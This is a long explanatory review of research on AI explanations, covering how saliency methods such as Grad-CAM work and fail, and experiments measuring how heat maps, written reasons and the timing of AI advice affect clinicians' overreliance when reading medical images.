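Bansal and colleagues found an exception to their own result on the Amazon book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge alone. With only eight mistakes among 50 reviews, this could be an accident of the selection, but it makes sense that an explanation can only draw people's attention to an error they are able to recognise.

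The error also has to be visible in the explanation. A wrong route through a maze crosses a wall, and the two population figures contradict the claim about Brazil. But a wrong prediction that a student will drop out may come with the same list of poor grades and unpaid fees as a right one, in which case checking every bar in the chart would not reveal the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP only roughly indicate what influenced a prediction and don't necessarily show whether it is true. This may be why text and bar charts changed so many minds in the student task without making people much more discerning.

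None of the successful designs depended on a delay. The coloured line appeared together with the AI's answer, and overreliance in the large mazes still fell. This suggests that ready-made explanations don't always stop people from thinking. For decisions, the effort of checking seems to matter more than when the explanation appears, provided there is something to check.

The maze result is weaker evidence about understanding. Someone who saw the line cross a wall knew that the answer was wrong, but not why the AI had ignored the wall or when it would do so again. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study needed to know why and when problems occurred, and they couldn't check their charts as quickly. To find out why the curve for age had a spike at 38, they would have had to search the census records for the altered values, which takes far more work than tracing a line through a maze.

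## What does a saliency map tell its reader?

A saliency map is harder to check than the coloured line in the maze. The line showed the AI's answer, and anyone could see when it crossed a wall. A saliency map shows the result of a calculation about the model. A radiologist can see at a glance whether the warm colours lie over the lungs, but those colours can mislead people who don't know how the software produced them.

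### Gradient maps

Making a map by covering parts of the image is slow because the model has to run again for each part. Gradient methods need only one run forward through the network and one calculation back through it.

An image classifier gives a score to each class, such as "pneumonia". The gradient of that score for a given pixel is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented maps based on this quantity:

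value at a pixel = ∂(class score) / ∂(pixel brightness)

Suppose the pneumonia score is 3a − 2b, where a and b are the brightnesses of two pixels. The gradients are 3 and −2. Some maps show only the size of each gradient, so both pixels look important and the reader can't tell that a higher b lowers the score.

A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If an X-ray has two shadows, and either alone is enough to give the highest possible score, fading one slightly changes nothing. Both shadows therefore have a gradient of zero, even though removing both would reverse the diagnosis. Researchers call this saturation. Integrated gradients reduce the problem by adding up the gradients as a blank image is gradually turned into the X-ray.

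### How Grad-CAM works

Many medical studies use Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly a certain pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex. It has four steps:

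1. Find the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, then stretch the grid to the size of the image.

In symbols, where y is the class score, Aₖ is feature map k and Z is its number of cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ, summed over all cells

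Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), summed over all feature maps

Here is an example with two feature maps of four cells each, and weights of 0.5 and −0.3:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 × first map | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 × second map | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
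| Finished map | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The top right cell is blank in the finished map, even though it counted against the class more strongly than the top left cell counted for it. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because such areas probably belong to other classes. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where someone asking about the cat doesn't want to see the dog. In an X-ray, however, the missing area might be a patch of healthy-looking lung that counted against pneumonia, which a doctor would want to know about.

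The averaging step causes a different problem. Suppose the first map's weight of 0.5 came from gradients of 2, 0, 0 and 0. Only the top left cell of that map then affects the score, at least for small changes. But Grad-CAM applies the average to every cell in the map, so the bottom right cell is the brightest in the picture.

HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which would give 2 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that, for networks that end in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM shows the locations the model used. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, and the areas it highlights are often bigger and rounder.

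Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that saliency maps can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. They trained a network that could not use the bottom 24% of any image, then gave it pictures with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. On a scale from 0 (no colour in the unusable part) to 100 (all colour in the unusable part), Grad-CAM averaged about 22. HiResCAM scored 0, but it left the bottom 61% of every image blank, including a large area that could still affect the output.

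### What readers wrongly infer from the colours

People can easily draw at least four unsupported conclusions from a saliency map. One is that the model used the highlighted region for the right reason. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains among the shortcuts X-ray models have learned. A map that highlights the drain may also cover the collapsed lung, so it would look right to a radiologist. But the model could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't had a drain inserted yet.

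A saliency map can highlight a sensible location even when the prediction is wrong. Grad-CAM can draw a map for any class the user chooses, so the maps for "benign" and "malignant" might both highlight the same lump. Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, observed that seemingly unreasonable predictions can have reasonable explanations. Software normally rescales each map to its own strongest point, so a map for a doubtful prediction can look as vivid as one for a confident prediction.

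Blank areas may also have affected the prediction. They might contain evidence against the class, as in the worked example, or evidence that the method missed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM's average gradient can miss evidence confined to a small area, and can weaken when the model is saturated.

Finally, the edge of the coloured area does not mark the edge of the disease. For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, Grad-CAM starts as a grid of 14 by 14 cells. When that grid is stretched over an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 2.5 centimetres wide, which is larger than many tumours. The smooth outline on the screen comes from blending neighbouring cells.

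### Checking maps against a broken model

If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

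Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients when working back through the network, gave almost the same map after the researchers randomised the whole model. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. Integrated gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird after several parts of the network were randomised, although their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. An outline of the right object is therefore poor evidence that a map explains the model.

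These checks are still in use, and some newer methods do badly on them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a method called SplitLRP barely changed when the last three layers were randomised, though it also warns that such tests have shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing the checks isn't enough. Grad-CAM passed, but it still highlighted areas that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented their network from using.

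### Can people spot a shortcut they don't know about?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known faults. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artefact to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time.

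When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, both for faulty models and for sound models that ignored the tag. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the sound one, so they were slightly closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag. None of the map methods reliably revealed the blur.

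The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Others saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced it. Half of the groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

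| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps rated the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, so the maps may have raised some doubt. But a 3 is neutral, so they didn't reject the faulty model. The warning didn't help people with maps, who gave the same ratings when they had it. Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model.

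This result casts some doubt on the idea that people need only reflect before seeing an explanation. People who were warned had something specific to look for, but the maps still didn't lead them to reject the model. Concept scores probably worked better because they put a number on the suspected shortcut, whereas people with maps had to judge how much a bright patch mattered. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, but it proposes a way to score explanation methods rather than showing that people can use them.

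### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others marked the same images to show how well people agree. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

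Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for nine of the findings, the Grad-CAM map's strongest point fell inside the outline 59.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the point a radiologist chose. The tenth finding was support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The model detected these very well (AUC 0.97), but the map's strongest point hit the device only about 36% of the time. The gap between maps and radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid.

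Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the maps or the models were at fault. If a model relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map will miss the radiologist's outline. An unfaithful map that always coloured the lungs would match the outline much better. Comparing maps with outlines therefore tests whether the maps are plausible, but it tests whether they are faithful only if the model used the outlined area.

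Gosai and colleagues also asked general-purpose AI models to point to each finding on a numbered grid. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was right 49.7% of the time. A model that can point to a disease when asked may still have based its diagnosis on something else, so asking it to point doesn't replace a saliency map.

### Tests of newer medical models

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoided the problem with outlines by first establishing which part of each X-ray a model needed. They studied six vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when they edited the finding out of the outlined area, and gave the same answer when they edited the rest of the image. This left 3,940 cases, including those in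 which the models reasoned step by step.

For direct answers, the researchers measured how well the maps from 11 existing methods overlapped with the outlined areas, where 100% is a perfect match. Grad-CAM scored 9% on the dataset with the smallest outlines and 34% on the one with the largest. The best existing method scored 39% on the latter, but by highlighting almost the entire image, which doesn't show a doctor which area matters.

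Xiong and colleagues propose a different method, MedFocus, which covers up one named part of the body at a time, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and reports the part that matters most to the answer. It scored 54% on the large outlines but only 15% on the small ones, where the best older method scored 14%. Its list of body parts came from the dataset with the large outlines, which may have given it an advantage there.

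Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested maps of attention, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each patch of an image. A faithful map would be brightest on the patches that most affect the model's answer. They covered the patches one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, brightness and effect had a slightly negative correlation (between −0.17 and −0.05). On a second dataset the correlation was about 0.06, so the maps gave almost no information about which patches mattered.

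Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. The software could still draw a heat map for the model, and a doctor who saw it would naturally assume that the model had used the X-ray.

For comparison, the researchers ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers and found that its maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. They take this as a sign that the failure is specific to vision-language models. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because only 20.9% of the total strength of one classifier's maps fell inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for MedGemma's best attention maps.

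Grad-CAM did fairly well on a newer kind of classifier in Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which compared seven methods on breast MRI scans. The test removes patches of the scan in order of their brightness on the map and tracks the model's confidence. With a faithful map, confidence should fall quickly, giving a low average. The result depended heavily on how the researchers removed the patches:

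| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches hidden inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

Using a map to choose which patches to black out was hardly better than choosing them at random. Black squares look nothing like a normal scan, so they probably disrupt the model wherever they are. When the researchers instead excluded the patches from the model's calculations, both maps beat random removal and Grad-CAM did best. Someone who ran only the first test might have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless.

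The same study gives a good reason not to judge maps by eye. In the cancer scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, but the methods had very different faithfulness scores. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the rankings might differ with a stronger model. Larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that they don't reliably produce better-placed explanations.

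### Using a map to test a suspicion

Developers can still use saliency maps to find faults, particularly when they already suspect one. Suppose an engineer thinks that a model for knee arthritis relies on a hospital's tag. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise choosing X-rays that contain the tag and drawing the map for the diagnosis that the tag would predict. If the map highlights the tag, the engineer should cover it or move it to another image and see whether the output changes, because a map can highlight the tag even when the model doesn't rely on it. The team that audited the COVID-19 classifiers ran a similar test by swapping the markers.

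*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a further comparison with random networks. The engineer would measure how well the map predicts the effect of covering each area, then repeat this for a set of networks with random weights. The map is informative only if its predictions are clearly more accurate than those of the random networks' maps. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a convincing test needs more than 20.

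Maps can also raise new suspicions if developers look at enough of them. SpRAy, a method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), groups the maps of many images by the model strategy they reflect. A group of X-rays whose maps all highlight the same corner would be worth investigating. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses explanations to search for shortcuts in four medical tasks, including detecting skin cancer and heart disease. But the work can be slow, and *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand.

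Some shortcuts have no visible location for a saliency map to highlight. Models can identify a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. If a diagnostic model used that information, its map might cover the lungs, and a doctor looking at that map alone would have no reason to suspect the shortcut. The model's developers could train a second model to predict race and check whether the two models' maps are similar, as the same research team did with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease.

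## How do explanations change the way clinicians read medical images?

Kaur and colleagues use a radiologist in their story about an explanation that comes too early. A doctor misled by a heat map could harm a patient. Several experiments have tested AI explanations on working clinicians, and most varied what the explanation contained. Fewer experiments have varied whether clinicians saw the AI's output before or after making their own reading, and in the most relevant of these the AI gave no explanation.

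### A box on the X-ray or a typical example

In 2022 a team of American computer scientists and radiologists compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 220 physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents, who are still training in their specialty. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two.

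Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. The researchers called the boxes local explanations. They called the typical X-rays global explanations because these were meant to show how the tool makes decisions in general.

| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
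| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Physicians clearly did better with boxes than with examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be chance. Most of the boxes' advantage came from two cases, a broken rib (64% correct with a box, 46% with an example) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% and 80%). A box around a broken rib shows a physician where to check for the break, which helps much more than a picture of someone else's broken rib. So the boxes probably worked at least partly as evidence about the patient, much as written arguments did on the law-school questions.

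The researchers also measured "simple trust", roughly how much physicians agreed with the advice per second spent on it. Boxes raised this score for both right and wrong advice, so the researchers warn that boxes may increase overreliance. But the score also rises if physicians agree just as often and read faster. Since accuracy with wrong advice barely differed, the evidence that boxes caused more overreliance is weak. Physicians were about equally confident with both kinds of explanation and found them about equally useful, so they seem not to have noticed that one was helping them more.

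When the AI's advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes and picked clearer examples for high-confidence advice, so physicians may have been responding to the quality of the explanation as well as to the reported confidence.

Everyone in this experiment opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, but nobody had to record a diagnosis first. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were still wrong. No group worked without the advice, so it is unknown how many of those errors the advice caused. All groups also received an explanation with the advice.

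### A heat map that showed the fault

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made both of those comparisons in a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The clinicians read short case histories of people with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

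Clinicians first worked through two cases alone, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then worked through six more with an AI's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age. The maps therefore showed that the model was relying on signs of old age, and a clinician who understood them could have ignored the prediction.

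| Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the maps recovered about 2.3 percentage points of lost accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect, reduced accuracy slightly, or restored more than half of the lost accuracy, but they very probably didn't restore all of it. This matters for regulation because recent guidance had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's errors.

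Sarah Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the map means. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to see a bright patch over bone as a sign of a problem. Training might help, but in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning about shortcuts made no difference to people who had saliency maps.

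This experiment comes closest to a real test of the vignette about the COVID-19 classifier, and the clinicians behaved much like the imagined radiologist. But it did not vary when the map appeared, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better with time to think before seeing it.

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might explain a model better than pictures do. Another team tried text, with discouraging results.

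### Written reasons, heat maps and both together

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students. They mainly sought people with training in chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists, because this group is often thought to gain most from AI help. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the software suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

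In a one-step workflow, participants saw 20 X-rays with only the AI's suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. A real model trained on sentences from radiologists' reports wrote the explanations, which typically gave the evidence for the finding and its location.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people shown only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people shown only heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people shown both. Text alone therefore led to more overreliance than either display with a heat map.

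Compared with no explanation, the effect of text depended heavily on the quality of the explanation, which three experienced radiologists had rated by how much of it was clinically correct. When quality was relatively high, text significantly increased agreement with wrong suggestions, by about 10 points.

An explanation can be mostly correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. It might accurately describe a shadow in the lower lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In one of the study's examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations misled people into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, but the explanations were so poor that they helped people see the mistake.

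The combined display worked best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a bad one. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone, and 4.3 or 6.3 points higher than with no explanation (the paper gives both figures). When the quality of the explanation and the suggestion did not match, accuracy was about 3.9 points lower than with no explanation, which largely cancelled out the gains, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

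This result suggests that better writing alone won't solve the problem. A model that describes X-rays more accurately should produce more convincing explanations for its right answers. It will also do so for its wrong answers, unless it makes fewer mistakes or expresses more doubt about them.

On average, participants ranked the model with written explanations first and the one with heat maps last, below the one with no explanations. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four "models" made equally accurate suggestions. Overreliance increased with text even though participants spent longer on each X-ray, 42.8 seconds compared with 36.0 seconds with no explanation. They must have spent some of the extra time reading.

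### Why the three experiments differ

None of these explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice. They helped more clearly when the advice was right, as with the boxes, or when a bad explanation revealed that the advice was wrong. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% after a saliency map was added. The gain from the map was not statistically significant. As in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction.

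The boxes may not be an exception, because their 7.5-point advantage was over another explanation, the typical examples. If those examples were a distraction, a suggestion with no explanation might have done as well as a box. Expert radiologists had also drawn the boxes, so they were better than most real software could produce. Kayser and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which is coarse and often highlights the wrong area.

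The tasks also differed. Knowing where to look helps much more with a broken rib than with heart failure, whose signs can be spread across the chest. The hospital clinicians also had to weigh symptoms and blood tests, which a heat map of the X-ray doesn't show. The participants in the text experiment only had to accept or reject one suggestion, so a fluent sentence supporting it may have influenced them more than it would have in an open-ended diagnosis.

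Expertise may explain some of the rest. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, while a general physician may have to rely on the AI's interpretation. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes expert radiologists who wrote reports using a model's full written reasoning. One reconsidered a case after the model connected an enlarged heart with hazy lungs and suggested possible heart failure. An expert can check such reasoning against the image. The radiologists also finished reports on abnormal X-rays in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes unaided, but this speed isn't evidence that they would catch the model's errors.

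### Recording findings before seeing the AI's

The best direct evidence on order comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven used a one-step workflow and eight used a two-step one. For every finding, the AI gave a confidence score and, if the score reached 60%, a red triangle, but no explanation.

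| | One-step workflow | Two-step workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding they reported but the AI hadn't flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Found the AI useful (share of X-rays) | 36% | 17% |

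*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree with one another.

Agreement with the AI looks high in both groups because most findings were absent from most dogs, and this was easy to see. On the findings the AI flagged, radiologists in the one-step workflow agreed with it more often than the other group. They seem to have done so whether it was right or wrong, which is why their overall accuracy was hardly any better (91%, against 90%).

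With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain. The four-point gap on wrong advice is about as large as its margin of error. Fogliato and colleagues also used one-sided tests for agreement and counted p-values below 0.1 as significant, a more lenient standard than usual.

The analysis of the red triangles is more persuasive. Only findings scored at 60% or higher had a triangle, but a finding scored at 59% is otherwise barely different from one scored at 60%. Radiologists in the one-step workflow reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the two-step workflow the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Those radiologists had made nearly all of their decisions before they saw any triangles, so most of their jump must reflect differences between the findings themselves. The difference between the two jumps, about 13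 points, is a rough estimate of how much the triangles affected which findings radiologists reported.

The triangles had less influence when a finding was critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 76% of the flagged non-critical findings in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, but the result fits the idea that people check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

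Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. People in the face-matching experiment were much more willing to switch. The two-step workflow protected the veterinary radiologists from some bad advice, but largely by leading them to ignore the AI's advice, good or bad, even though the AI was more accurate (94%) than they were. Fogliato and colleagues compare the second step to an interruption, because people have to reopen work they had finished. Both workflows took a little over three minutes per X-ray on average.

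When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases in the one-step workflow and 9% in the two-step workflow. When they and the AI agreed that a finding was present, the one-step group wanted a second opinion less often (1%, against 3%). Radiologists who saw the AI's output early seem to have been more likely to treat disagreement as a reason for doubt than those who had already committed to a reading. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, which makes the percentages uncertain. But if the pattern is real, seeing the AI's output early can prompt useful caution that agreement rates don't measure.

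*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found the opposite effect of order on agreement among physicians diagnosing cases with a language-model agent. Those who brought their own hypotheses to the agent (the serial group) agreed with it more than those who worked alongside it throughout. However, the task was not image reading, and an agent that presents evidence gives people more reason to change their minds than a triangle does. The groups were also small and unequal, with five specialists in the serial group and a mix of specialists and residents in the other.

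### Concurrent readers, second readers and independent readers

Long before the current generation of AI, radiologists had to choose when to see a computer's findings. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a scan. It can show its marks only after the radiologist has searched the image, as a "second reader", or from the start, as a "concurrent reader". Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* that second-reader CAD preserves the radiologist's habitual search, while concurrent CAD may change it from the outset.

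A mark or a score gives the radiologist little explanation. It shows where the software found something, and perhaps how suspicious the finding was, but not what made it suspicious. Much of the radiology evidence on the order of presentation is therefore about the timing of advice that comes with little or no explanation.

AI advice can strongly influence clinicians even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a smaller effect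 in a more recent study in Milan, where readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. He calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring. It probably is easy, and the veterinary study gives it some support. But that study also suggests that people who have committed to their own reading may ignore help they need.

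Using AI as a second reader does not always make clinicians re-examine the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, which at least sends them back to the image, and sometimes that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so the output served more as reassurance.

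In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram, and an AI can replace one of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers responded when the first reading came from an AI. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a human colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%, compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers may have been more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague, which suggests that people can over-rely on colleagues as well as on AI.

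Direct comparisons of when to show AI information should become more common. The RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, said in 2025 that a Dutch-led team was testing whether mammogram readers should see it as soon as they open a case or only on request.

### Where readers look

Eye-tracking can show where clinicians look before they decide. The same team, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, had already used it in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* to follow 12 breast radiologists through 150 mammography examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases better, and the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%). Their reading time hardly changed.

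Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the AI marks the right places. If the AI misses a cancer, following its marks leads the reader away from the cancer.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how readers perform when the AI misses a cancer. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with commercial AI. The cases deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. Readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of AI marks as a sign that nothing was wrong.

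Readers did better with the AI even on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may simply have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would raise accuracy on healthy cases and lower it on missed cancers. The design can't rule that out because everyone read without the AI first.

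Readers' eye movements changed very little. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 32-point drop in detection. Readers may have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them.

Marking suspected abnormalities on an image doesn't always narrow a clinician's search. Matsumoto and colleagues showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lung nodules, then the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later. When a nodule was correctly marked, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box, but they also looked at more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Practice may explain part of this extra searching, because the session without boxes always came second.

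The three radiologists also reacted very differently to errors, so an average would not describe any of them well. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, one radiologist's correct readings fell from 7 to 2, while the others' fell from 12 to 11 and from 12 to 10.

While these studies tracked responses to marks and scores, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested a written explanation designed to prompt people to re-examine the image. Their 56 participants, from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was simulated and was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs.

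| When the advice was wrong | No card available | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back and forth between the advice and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Seconds spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

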